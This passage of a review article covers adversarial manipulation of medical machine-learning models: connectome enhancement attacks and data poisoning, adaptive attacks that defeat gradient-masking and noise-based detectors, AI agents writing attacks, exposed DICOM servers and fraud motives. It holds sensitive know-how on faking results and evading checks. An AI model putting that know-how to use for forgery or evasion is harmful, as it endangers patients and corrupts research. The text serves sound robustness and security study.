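| Relatives split between training and test groups | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Correction for factors such as age made on everyone at once | −0.05 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

The second row shows how one careless step can produce a publishable result from chance matches. Among 35,778 connections, many will match the attention scores by chance. If researchers pick the best 5% using everyone's data, they pick connections that also happen to match the test participants' scores, and splitting the data into training and test groups afterward doesn't fix this. The effect was smallest in the largest dataset, which had nearly 8,000 children, because chance matches are weaker in a large sample.

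Repeat scans of the same person can inflate prediction results because a connectome partly identifies the person it came from. *Identifiability in Functional Connectivity May Unintentionally Inflate Prediction Results* describes 3,843 scans of 1,529 people, in which a scan's closest match was another scan of the same person 62.5% of the time. A model trained on one of a person's scans can match a later scan to it and repeat the label.

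Leakage has caused harm. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe a prominent 2017 paper that claimed to predict suicidal thoughts in young people. When other researchers removed the leakage, the model had no predictive power. The paper had 254 citations by then and has since been retracted.

With selective exclusion, a researcher can run the model, see whom it gets wrong and find a reason to drop some of those people from the dataset. If a model is right about 110 of 200 people, its accuracy is 55%. Dropping 40 of the 90 it got wrong raises that to 69%, provided the other predictions stay the same. *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* reports that models tend to fail for people who don't fit the typical profile in the sample, so a researcher could, more subtly, exclude those people without running the model first.

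Selective exclusion is easy to disguise because honest studies also exclude people. The enhancement experiment used the 245 participants who remained after the team removed scans that missed part of the brain or had other problems. Wu and colleagues think readers can detect selective exclusion if researchers faithfully report their criteria and the characteristics of the sample, but a dishonest researcher may not do so.

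The practices differ most in what happens when a careful outsider runs a correct analysis on the released data.

| Practice | What it changes | Result of a correct analysis of the released data |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement attack | Every participant's features | The same false accuracy |
| Data poisoning | Some of the training data | Normal accuracy overall, errors in the chosen cases |
| Data leakage | Only the analysis | The true accuracy |
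| Selective exclusion | Which people are included | The same false accuracy, until someone restores the missing people |

### Which checks would expose an enhancement attack

Sharing code and data is the usual remedy for unreliable research, and it works well against leakage. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe a case in which an outside reader noticed that a preprint on detecting pneumonia had X-rays of the same patients in both the training and test sets, and its authors quickly corrected it. After an enhancement attack, however, the code contains no error to find. Anyone who runs it on the altered data will get 99% again, so sharing makes the false result look more trustworthy.

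The *Patterns* team could not share the scans, so anyone who wants to repeat the work has to get them from the original archives. A forger who altered a private copy would therefore be caught as soon as someone else reran the analysis on the archive's version. The risk of undetected forgery is greater when a laboratory collects its own scans, or releases finished connectomes that nobody compares with the originals.

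An accuracy of 99% across four psychiatric groups should arouse suspicion because it is far above what the field usually achieves, but a forger can alter the data less and stop at a believable figure. Published correlations already run as high as about 0.9, often in small samples, so even a large exaggeration might not stand out.

Checking which connections a model uses may not reveal tampering either. Neuroscience News' *Noise is the Signal* reports on a 2026 study from Scheinost's laboratory that ranked connections by how strongly they related to an outcome and divided them into ten groups. In data from more than 12,000 people, models built on the weaker groups often predicted about as well as models built on the top group. If real information is spread this widely, a model's use of thousands of weak connections is not evidence of tampering.

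Replication in new data is a much stronger check, because nobody has added the pattern to the new participants' data. A failed replication is still hard to interpret, because accuracy can also fall for models built without manipulation. Wu and colleagues cite two studies where this happened, with about 1,000 people in the new sample. Differences between scanners or groups of people can cause the drop.

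To narrow down the cause, the replicating team can apply the original model to their participants and also train a new model on them. If the scanner caused the failure, the original model should fail but the new one should recover much of the accuracy. Both should fail if the original result came from an enhancement attack, leakage or luck, so distinguishing among these requires inspecting the code and, as Wu and colleagues point out, the raw data. They add that replication studies are still rare in this field, although they knew of no actual enhancement attack.

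Even high accuracy on a second dataset may not show that a model's performance is genuine. The first version of *Enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*, the preprint behind the gradient-based paper, described a third technique, which falsely improved accuracy by up to 38% when a model was trained on one dataset and tested on another. The abstract of the August 2023 revision omits this technique and lists only two. The revision also reports a smaller advantage for the favoured model, 17% instead of 50%, with a closer match between the original and altered data.

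The claim deserves less weight because it was dropped in the revision, but the idea is plausible. In principle, a forger might not even have to alter the second dataset. When there are far more connections than participants, a linear model can nearly always find a direction that separates the groups in any sample, even a meaningless one. A forger with the second dataset could find that direction and build it into the first. A model trained on the first would then do well on the second but fail on a third that the forger had never seen. A convincing replication therefore needs participants whose data the original team could not have seen when they released theirs.

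A lockbox can provide such data from the start. Researchers set aside part of the data and do not touch it until the final evaluation, which Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend as a safeguard against leakage. A lockbox that researchers keep themselves offers no protection against a forger, but if someone else keeps it and withholds the diagnoses, the forger doesn't know which way to nudge each person's data.

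The remaining option is to track the data's provenance. *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* suggests tools such as DataLad, which record every version of a dataset, but warns that a forger could alter the data before the record begins. The record would therefore have to start at the scanner, for instance with a signature like those proposed for hospital images, and continue through each processing step. An independent team could then recompute the connectomes from the signed scans and retrain the model. If the high accuracy disappears, the data were changed at some point after the scan.

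The recomputed connectomes would not match the released ones exactly, even if everyone was honest. Kiar and colleagues found that, with structural connectomes, rounding errors during processing can noticeably change a classifier's accuracy. A fall in accuracy from 99% to 50% after recomputing would be unmistakable, but a forger who had raised accuracy from 55% to 65% could blame rounding. Averaging over several processing runs would weaken that excuse. The record also has to cover the diagnoses and test scores, because a forger who can't alter the scans might change the labels to fit them.

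### Why a robustness test would pass the altered model

An enhancement attack moves people's data away from the boundary between the groups, so the model is harder to fool on the altered data and scores better on a robustness test.

In the invented example above, the forger's pattern moves each group's average 0.02 × 35,778 ≈ 716 units from the boundary, while the natural standard deviation within a group is only about 38 units. Suppose a linear model has learned this pattern, and a tester attacks it with a budget of ε = 0.015 for each connection. The worst attack moves a person by 0.015 × 35,778 ≈ 537 units. This leaves the average person 179 units on the correct side, nearly five standard deviations from the boundary, so robust accuracy stays close to 100%. Random noise would have even less effect. Without the planted pattern, most people would be within about 38 units of the same model's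 boundary, and the attack would push practically all of them to the wrong side.

A strong attack might find other weaknesses in a neural network trained on enhanced data, but these would be flaws in the network and would not reveal that the biomarker is false. In the linear case, a regulator or journal that ranked models by robust accuracy would prefer the fraudulent model.

The outcome of a robustness test depends on where the participants come from. If the tester scans new people, the model's accuracy falls to about chance before any attack begins. If the tester uses a held-out portion of the released dataset, the forger has already altered those participants' data too, and no choice of attack or attack budget will reveal the forgery.

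## How to test robustness and repair a model that fails

A robustness test can measure how disturbed inputs affect a model trained on sound data, but it cannot expose a forged dataset. A 2021 ISO technical report defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". Balli, Stendardo and colleagues point out in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) that nobody can check that in practice. Testers therefore measure one of several narrower properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

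### Four properties called robustness

*Worst-case robustness* means that no change within the perturbation budget makes the model wrong. For a model $f$ and $n$ test cases $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the share of cases that no permitted change can break is

$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big].$$

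Here $\delta$ is the change, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means that no pixel moves by more than ε, and the bold 1 counts a case if the condition in brackets holds. Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so testers search for a harmful one with an attack such as PGD. A successful attack shows that a case can be broken, but a better attack might succeed where this one fails, so the robust accuracy measured in a test is an upper bound on $A(\varepsilon)$.

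*Certified robustness* replaces the search with a proof that no change within the budget can alter the answer. The proof is simple for a linear model with weights $w$ and constant $b$. The worst attack shifts the score by ε times the total size of the weights, so the answer cannot change if

$$|w \cdot x + b| > \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

In the connectome example near the start, the participant's score was 0.3 and the absolute values of the 35,778 weights add up to about 35.8. The diagnosis is therefore certified for any budget below 0.3 / 35.8 ≈ 0.0084, but not for the budget of 0.02 used there. For deep networks the exact calculation usually takes too much computation, so certification methods compute a conservative bound instead. The share of cases that are both correct and certified is therefore a lower bound on $A(\varepsilon)$. If 60% of scans are correctly classified and certified,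 and 75% are still correctly classified after an attack at the same budget, $A(\varepsilon)$ is between 60% and 75%.

A certificate guarantees robustness only against the changes its proof covers. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that researchers have attacked certified defences too, for example with the Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues. This attack makes changes that are larger than the certificate covers but still hard to notice, so a patient could get a wrong diagnosis even though the proof is correct.

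*Probabilistic robustness* is the chance that the model gives the right answer when the disturbance is random. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define it for a single image as

$$R(x,\varepsilon) = \Pr_{\delta \sim D}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big], \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the distribution from which the tester draws the disturbances. They consider this more relevant to practice than the worst case, because it measures how often errors happen and not just whether one is possible. That is a good argument for accidents. It does not apply to an attacker, who has no reason to draw from $D$.

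*Robustness to natural corruption* is accuracy under specific realistic disturbances, such as blur or a change of brightness. It has no standard formula, and a pixel budget would help little because motion blur can change many pixels by large amounts. Zhang and colleagues combine this property with the previous one by applying six natural corruptions at random. A ResNet-18 sorted undisturbed images of bowel tissue into nine classes with 90.7% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 66.0% with defocus and 40.2% with motion blur. A larger network, ResNet-50, was more accurate on the undisturbed images but about equally accurate with motion blur, at 40.7%.

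The choice of corruptions matters as much as the choice of ε does in an attack. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard network on the same tissue collection with different corruptions. The network's accuracy averaged 24.9%, lower than the ResNet-18's result for motion blur alone. The two teams used different networks and slightly different measures of accuracy, but much of the gap probably comes from the type and strength of the corruptions.

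### The steps of a sound test

The tester begins with the threat model, because it determines which attacks are relevant. The dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' example can change every pixel but may know nothing about the insurer's model. In a worst-case test, the tester usually assumes that the attacker knows everything, including any defence. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) traces this assumption to a principle of cryptography that Claude Shannon stated as "The enemy knows the system".

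The tester then sets the budget, which should be no larger than the biggest change that leaves the correct diagnosis the same. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a paper that claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits after an attacker had changed 55 pixels. Changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit, so the claim could hardly be true. For medical data, clinicians should check the altered examples, as they did in the ECG study by Han and colleagues. The tester also has to state the brightness scale on which ε is measured.

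A single budget can give a misleading picture. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports these results for one network that classifies small everyday photographs:

| Budget | None | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.1% | 86.4% | 80.4% | 66.7% | 43.5% |

A manufacturer could truthfully give the robust accuracy of this network as 86% or as 43%.

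The tester then runs several strong attacks and counts the model as robust on a scan only if its prediction stays correct under all of them. A common starting point is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. PGD needs enough steps and random starting points that adding more no longer lowers the model's accuracy. If the model has a defence, the tester also needs an *adaptive attack*, designed to get round that defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says a test without one is of very limited use, because researchers tuned the existing attacks against earlier defences.

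The test should include black-box attacks even when the threat model gives the attacker full knowledge. An attack that only submits queries has less information than a white-box attack, so if it does better, the white-box attack isn't working properly. Transfer attacks, which reuse changes made against a substitute model, are a weaker check. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best of them typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of moderate robustness.

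Corruption tests are a separate step. They use disturbances that suit each type of data, such as movement for MRI, poor electrode contact for EEG and variations in staining for tissue slides. Ideally, the tester bases the strength of each disturbance on measurements of real faults.

The tester should also break the results down by diagnosis, scanner, hospital and patient group, because an average can hide differences as large as the one between gliomas and meningiomas in the brain tumour classifier.

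The last step is a report with the uncertainty. Suppose 300 of 400 scans survive every attack. The robust accuracy is 75%, with a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{400}} \approx 0.042,$$

or about 4 percentage points. For a subgroup of 40 scans with the same survival rate, the margin would be about 13 points, so a test needs enough cases from each group that matters.

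This margin covers only the chance variation in which scans were tested, and it assumes that the scans are independent, for instance because each comes from a different patient. It does not account for a weak attack. If a stronger attack later broke another 100 scans, the robust accuracy would drop to 50%, far below the original range of 71% to 79%. The report should therefore present 75% as an upper estimate for the stated budget and list the attacks used to obtain it.

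If a model never fails under 300 independent random disturbances, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 1%. A model with failure rate $p$ would pass all 300 with probability $(1-p)^{300}$, which is about 5% when $p$ = 1%. If all 300 disturbances were applied to one scan, the result applies only to that scan.

The result also doesn't measure robustness to deliberately chosen disturbances. In the connectome example, a tester could draw random disturbances for years without seeing a failure, but could find one in a single step with FGSM.

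### Defences that hid their gradients

A gradient attack uses a calculated gradient to choose whether to brighten or darken each pixel. A defence can round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attack fails. Harmful changes still exist, because a slightly larger change can move a pixel to the next level.

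In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven owed their apparent robustness to missing or unusable gradients. To get past a step like rounding, they ran the defence as normal but calculated the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. When a defence altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Without additional adversarial training, those six were left with accuracies between 0% and 9%.

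The other two defences used adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on small photographs at a budget of about 8/255, and the new attacks did not disprove its inventors' claims.

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a test has run into hidden gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
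- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some cases.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some defences hide their gradients without showing the signs on the list.

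By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues bypassed all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network, which made the output change abruptly and the gradients useless. The team averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly different versions of the image at each step of the attack, and accuracy fell to 0%. When the defence was combined with adversarial training, accuracy still fell to 0.16%, so the defence had cancelled the protection that this training normally gives.

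Another of the thirteen defenses looked sound to Tramèr and colleagues at first. It used a separate detector for each class, and its inventors had tested it with an attack designed for it. But their attack used part of its budget trying to fool every detector, when it needed to fool only one. Correcting that mistake lowered the robust accuracy of one version from 30% to 11%.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that experts must design adaptive attacks by hand, but automated tools have since taken over some of this work. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a program that builds an attack to suit each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better.

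AI agents can now attempt the whole task. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the paper and code for published defences and asked them to write attacks. In the first version, the best agent broke 21% of the defences implemented in real research code. In the later conference version, several agents together broke 37%. Much stronger models have appeared since then, so a developer could probably do better today. The developer can easily verify a successful attack by running the model on the altered images. A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because Carlini and colleagues count over thirty published defences that turned out to be ineffective when others analysed them.

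### A radiology detector and its untested claim

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) presents a detector for radiology and eye images. The detector adds weak random noise to an image and compares the model's prediction before and after. The prediction should barely change on a clean image but move back towards the true class on an attacked one, because the noise disrupts the attacker's pattern. The detector raises an alarm if the change is more than twice the standard deviation measured on clean images.

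The team tested three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, using FGSM, PGD and two other standard attacks. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of the attacked images and raised false alarms on 3.0% of the clean ones. These figures exclude attacks that failed to change the model's answer. When one test on chest X-rays included them, the detector caught 86.1%. The 94.8% figure is more relevant to patient safety, because a failed attack does not mislead the model, but a hospital checking its scans for any tampering would care about the 86.1%.

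Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also claim "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" as a strength of their method, but they report no attempt to craft one. They argue that noise destroys information, which makes it hard to design an attack that survives the noise. Han and colleagues had already produced ECG attacks that usually survived added noise and smoothing.

The attacks in the detector's test were also easy to undo. The multi-step attacks stopped as soon as the model changed its answer, which leaves an image just over the boundary between healthy and diseased, where a little noise can push it back. An attacker could continue until the model was very confident in the wrong answer. The model converts a score $s$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. If noise lowers the score by 1, a prediction of 60%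 falls to about 36%, which is easy to spot, but a prediction of 99.9% falls only to 99.7%. Noise might lower the score of a confident attack by much more than 1, so only an experiment can show whether such an attack would evade the detector.

The history of a similar detector gives reason to expect that some adaptive attack would evade this one. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, also looked for unusual changes in a model's output after adding noise. They reported catching 99% of attacks on small photographs with under 1% false alarms, and wrote that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector".

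Hosseini and colleagues evaded the detector the same year. They computed images whose scores, with and without noise, resembled those of ordinary photographs from the wrong class. The detector caught at most 2.2% of these images, even at a setting that allowed 5% false alarms. They then trained a new detector on the images, and it caught 62.7% of them. After they adapted the attack again, detection fell to 1.7%. Tramèr and colleagues separately reduced detection to 0% for both the original detector and a second one that relied partly on noise.

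Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska cite none of this work. The earlier attacks refute the argument that noise rules out an adaptive attack, but they don't prove that their detector would fail, because it differs in its details and handles medical images with two classes. For now, the 94.8% applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't try to avoid it.

### Training on adversarial examples

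A developer whose model fails the test has several ways to repair it. Kulkarni and colleagues pass on a classification with three groups of defences, which process the data, change the model or add a second model to catch attacks. Adversarial training changes the model, and it has held up better than most alternatives when researchers have attacked it. In the form that Mądry and colleagues used, it solves

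$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack that looks for the most harmful change to each training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss on the altered images. Having to repeat the attack as the weights change slows training.

The larger drawback is usually lower accuracy on unaltered images, known as clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models for everyday photographs with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmarks. Bunzel points out that papers on robust models rarely report the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model, so readers cannot see the loss. In a hospital, a loss of 5 points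 would mean 500 more errors in every 10,000 scans, even if no one ever attacked the model.

The loss is similar in medical imaging. Mouton and colleagues trained networks on five public collections of small medical images, with and without adversarial training. At a budget of 4/255, AutoAttack reduced the ordinary networks to practically 0% accuracy, while the adversarially trained ones kept between 57% and 74% but lost between 2 and 12 points of clean accuracy. The table shows the two collections for which the paper describes the largest losses. The corrupted images include blurred, noisy and compressed versions.

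| Collection | Clean images: ordinary → adversarial training | Corrupted images: ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue slides | 88.6% → 76.1% | 24.9% → 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% → 72.6% | 27.7% → 60.9% |

Another experiment in the paper helps explain the loss. The team altered each training image so that a network put it in a randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. The images looked unchanged to a person, so the new labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these images still classified 59.2% of the original tissue images correctly, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% of chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. The faint patterns that attacks exploit therefore carry real information about the diagnosis. Adversarial training discourages a network from using them, which makes it harder to fool but less accurate.

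Adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images in all but one of the five collections, the chest X-rays. Training for one kind of robustness can therefore help with another. Training directly on blurred and noisy images may work better, but Mouton and colleagues did not compare the two. Their images were also only 32 pixels wide, and the corruptions were artificial.

Balli and colleagues found no such trade-off. Their model helps hospitals reduce the radiation dose of CT scans. It takes scans of a phantom, a plastic block with small cylinders inside, as input and predicts where a cylinder is and how confident a human observer would be of seeing it. If the cylinders stay visible at a lower dose, the hospital can use that dose. During training, the team gave equal weight to clean images and adversarial images computed as training went on.

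Before adversarial training, an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error succeeded on 52% of images. Afterwards it succeeded on 7%, or on 13% when the training also covered attacks on the predicted position. The model's ability to find and locate the cylinders did not change significantly.

The gain in robustness may be smaller than it appears. The attack's formula sets no limit on the size of the change, so by the reasoning of Athalye and colleagues, it should succeed on practically every image. It failed on almost half the images even before the model had any defence, so it was probably missing harmful changes that existed. Part of the fall from 52% to 7% could have happened because the training made such changes harder to find, rather than less common. A one-step attack still succeeded on about 60% of images at its most effective budget, compared with 75% before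 the training, although it now almost always failed at budgets up to about 0.01. Running PGD with many steps at each budget would give a clearer answer.

The finding that accuracy did not suffer is more convincing, but it comes from images of plain cylinders in plastic. A network may be able to find those without faint patterns but still need such patterns to distinguish two kinds of tissue.

### Changing the input, adding a detector or switching networks

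Input processing, such as compressing or smoothing an image, is meant to remove the attacker's pattern before the image reaches the model. The developer can add it without retraining the model. Gerhart and Iyangar report that adversarial training alone reduced their skin-lesion classifier's accuracy on clean images by 12%, while combining it with compression, filtering and noise removal reduced accuracy by only 3% and blocked 72% of adversarial images. But they also write that the combination preserved 89% of the original accuracy, which would be a loss of 11%, not 3%, so the figures are no basis for choosing a defence.

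Processing can also do harm, as when Gabriel and Yusuf blurred attacked chest X-rays and the model's accuracy fell further. An attacker who knows about the processing can usually adapt the attack to it, as Athalye and colleagues did with defences that cleaned the image first. A fair test therefore attacks the processing and the model together, and measures accuracy on clean images with the processing switched on.

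A detector does not change the model's accuracy, but it gives staff more work. At the radiology detector's 3.0% false-alarm rate, a hospital that processed 1,000 unaltered scans a day would have to investigate about 30 false alarms. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) notes that neither detection nor noise removal guarantees robustness, since the model has no protection against attacks they miss. Digitally signing the scan is a more reliable check for changes made after capture.

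Switching to another architecture may make a model more robust without reducing its accuracy, but the advantage of the vision transformers in the 2022 pathology study almost disappeared at a larger perturbation budget. Developers who choose a network for its robustness should therefore compare candidates across the full range of budgets that clinicians consider realistic.

Failures under natural corruption often have a simpler remedy. The seizure detector that lost its signal to electrode noise would probably do much better if it filtered out slow waves before scaling the recording. Leaving out dead channels similarly helped one of the EEG foundation models. Neither repair would stop an attacker, but loose electrodes are likely to be far more common in hospitals than attacks.

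## Who could attack a medical model, and whether anyone has

Unlike a loose electrode, an attack requires a person with a motive, a way to reach the data, and no easier way to get the same result. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues looked for such people in American health care. The article followed their experiment on eye, chest and skin images. Their main suspects are insiders who already handle the data as part of their work.

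### Billing providers

A clinic that charges for each procedure earns more when insurers approve more of its claims. Insurers screen claims with automated fraud detectors, and many have begun to ask for images or notes as proof. Finlayson and colleagues extend their example of a dishonest dermatologist whose insurer pays to remove a mole only after a melanoma classifier has checked the photograph. They expect the dermatologist to start by submitting photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer then began checking that each photograph came from the right patient, the dermatologist would have a reason to alter the real photograph imperceptibly.

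The dermatologist has full control of the photograph but probably knows little about the model. Learning about it by trial and error would be risky, because a query attack can take hundreds of attempts and each attempt would be an insurance claim. Computing the change to the photograph on a substitute model avoids this problem, and would work best if the insurer had built its classifier on a public model. The fraud could also be hard to prove. Finlayson and colleagues point out that for many moles, no single doctor can say definitively from a photograph whether they are cancerous, so a dermatologist who altered only photographs of borderline cases could defend every diagnosis.

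Most dishonest providers don't need adversarial attacks. Upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the one performed, takes no technical skill, and Finlayson and colleagues call it rampant. Some doctors exaggerate how long an anaesthetic lasted. The article describes medical fraud as a $250 billion industry, and presumably nearly all of that fraud is committed without adversarial methods. These methods could still make billing fraud more efficient. For example, a provider could use them to search for combinations of billing codes that raise the payment without alerting the fraud detector, and a robustness test on images would not catch this.

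Patients can cheat insurers too. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of someone who fakes a car accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan. That forgery has to convince both a doctor and any software that reads the scan, so it belongs with the inserted tumours rather than with near-invisible noise.

### Insurers

An insurer saves money when a model rejects claims. It doesn't need to tamper with photographs, because it chooses the model and sets the score a claim needs for approval. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, a critique of the *Science* article, complains that the article mostly neglects insurers as possible attackers.

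Slee quotes an older paper on doctors and reimbursement rules, which mentions the suspicion that some insurers routinely refuse treatment they should cover and then approve the cases that people appeal. Suppose an insurer's model refuses 100 valid claims and 60 of the patients appeal successfully. The insurer keeps the money for the other 40 without altering any image. The model works as its owner intends, so it could pass any robustness test. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the refusals with independent diagnoses.

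### Trial sponsors and researchers

A company that sponsors a drug trial can gain far more from one result than a clinic can from one claim. Finlayson and colleagues note that regulators, including the FDA, were interested in using algorithmic biomarkers as trial endpoints, the outcomes used to judge a treatment. If the endpoint were a model's reading of scans taken before and after treatment, the sponsor could add adversarial noise to the later scans. Some might do this out of greed, but Finlayson and colleagues also imagine people who "adjust" a borderline result because they believe the product will save lives.

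A sponsor that collects the scans itself has all the access it needs to alter them. If the trial's protocol names the model, the sponsor may also be able to get a copy and mount a white-box attack. But the design of the trial can limit the damage. Suppose half the patients receive the drug, half receive a placebo, and the sponsor doesn't know who got which. Noise that makes every later scan look ten points better improves both groups' scores by ten points and leaves the difference between them unchanged. To make the drug look effective, the sponsor would have to know who received it, or run a trial with no comparison group. Even then, sending the scans directly from each hospital to an independent laboratory would make tampering harder.

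Sponsors also have older ways to manipulate trial results, such as dropping patients who did badly or choosing the endpoint after seeing the results. Reviewers know to look for these and can often find them by comparing the published trial with its original plan, but that comparison would not reveal adversarial noise in the scans.

Academic researchers have as much control over their data, usually with less oversight. They may want a publication or a grant, and Wu and colleagues add that someone could exaggerate the effect of a drug or treatment to mislead investors. Inventing results or excluding inconvenient participants is easier than an enhancement attack, but the attack's false result survives when other people reanalyse the released data. The attack therefore becomes more attractive as more journals insist on seeing the data.

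### Outside criminals

Someone outside the hospital might want money, revenge or political influence. Mirsky and colleagues imagine an attacker who adds cancer to a political candidate's scan so that the candidate steps down. They also imagine a criminal who alters a few scans in an archive and demands payment for revealing which ones. Both plans require a forgery that can deceive the radiologist who reads the scan, because an adversarial example would change only the software's answer.

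Ordinary ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, is simpler and already works. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* that attacks on Ascension Health and Change Healthcare in 2024 forced hospitals to cancel procedures, divert ambulances and return to manual charts. Imaging is a particularly vulnerable target, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), which covers a talk by four people who wrote new cybersecurity guidelines for radiology. A criminal who can alter a hospital's scans could probably lock them instead, without knowing any anatomy or machine learning.

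Getting access may not be difficult. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested whether an intruder could intercept and alter CT scans on its network, and found that one could after a very short time in the building. They used a scan of a medical dummy, so no patient was at risk. The network transmitted the scan in readable form, even over a connection that should have encrypted it. The team reported the weaknesses to the hospital and its software supplier. This was one hospital several years ago, but the test shows that forgeries like those in the radiologist trial could be made on a working hospital's network.

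Some imaging servers are open to anyone on the internet. In January 2026, Yaben and colleagues scanned for DICOM servers. They removed 2,625 addresses (39% of the apparent total) that looked like decoys or measurement errors. Of the rest, 3,979 accepted connections without a login and used no encryption, and 1,551 of those ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

For ethical reasons, the team did not try to read or change any records on these servers. Instead, they installed six DICOM products in their own laboratory. With the standard settings, any program that connected could read and store files. An intruder could therefore probably add altered images to many of the exposed servers.

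Other surveys give different totals. Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, found 1,780 DICOM services with authentication flaws in October 2025. Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, counted 3,627 exposed servers in November and December, using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Their count may include decoys, because about a third of the servers did not supply the software identifier that DICOM requires, and Yaben and colleagues treated a missing identifier as a sign of a decoy.

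Not all the exposed servers are hospital archives, either. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals and several more to clinics, and about half of the services had gone offline by April. But many of the servers probably hold patient data. Yaben and colleagues cite an earlier survey that did look at the contents of 3,806 servers and found more than 16 million personal records.

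### What intruders do with a decoy

To learn what intruders want, Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues (2026), in *DICOMHawk*, ran fake imaging servers at a university and on rented machines in New York and Frankfurt. Over 424 days, with a gap in the records in late 2025, they counted 67 attacks with a medical connection from 15 internet addresses. Of these, 40 were failed attempts to log in, 26 were searches of the patient records, and one was a request to download a study.

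To replace a scan with an altered one, an intruder would have to upload an image, and nobody did. Even the 26 searches may overstate criminal interest, because 17 came from two academic institutions. Elzer and colleagues think the busier one was probably conducting a research survey.

Two other decoys recorded similar behaviour. Brüggemann and colleagues ran one for nine months and received 3,425 DICOM requests, of which 87% only checked the connection and 12% were searches. Yaben and colleagues saw 15 searches in 324 days, all from three sources. Most of their visitors tested the connection and left. They suspect that skilled intruders recognised the decoy because Shodan had publicly labelled it as one. Elzer and colleagues' server was better disguised, and Shodan listed it as a real medical device, but it still received no uploads.

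The decoys are reasonable evidence that the people who scan the internet for imaging servers want to find or copy records, not change them. They are much weaker evidence about targeted attacks. None of the three was inside a hospital's network, and someone who wanted to alter a particular patient's scan would have no reason to visit a server without that patient's records. Insiders wouldn't encounter the decoys either, because they wouldn't come in from the internet.

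### Clinicians and the workaround objection

A doctor might manipulate a model's input for the patient's sake. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs the opioid painkiller OxyContin, but an insurer's risk model would block the prescription. The doctor could get it approved by typing carefully chosen billing codes or phrases into the patient's record. In the article's illustration, replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" changes the predicted risk of opioid abuse from high to low. The doctor needs only permission to write notes. The doctor could honestly appeal instead, but there may not be enough time.

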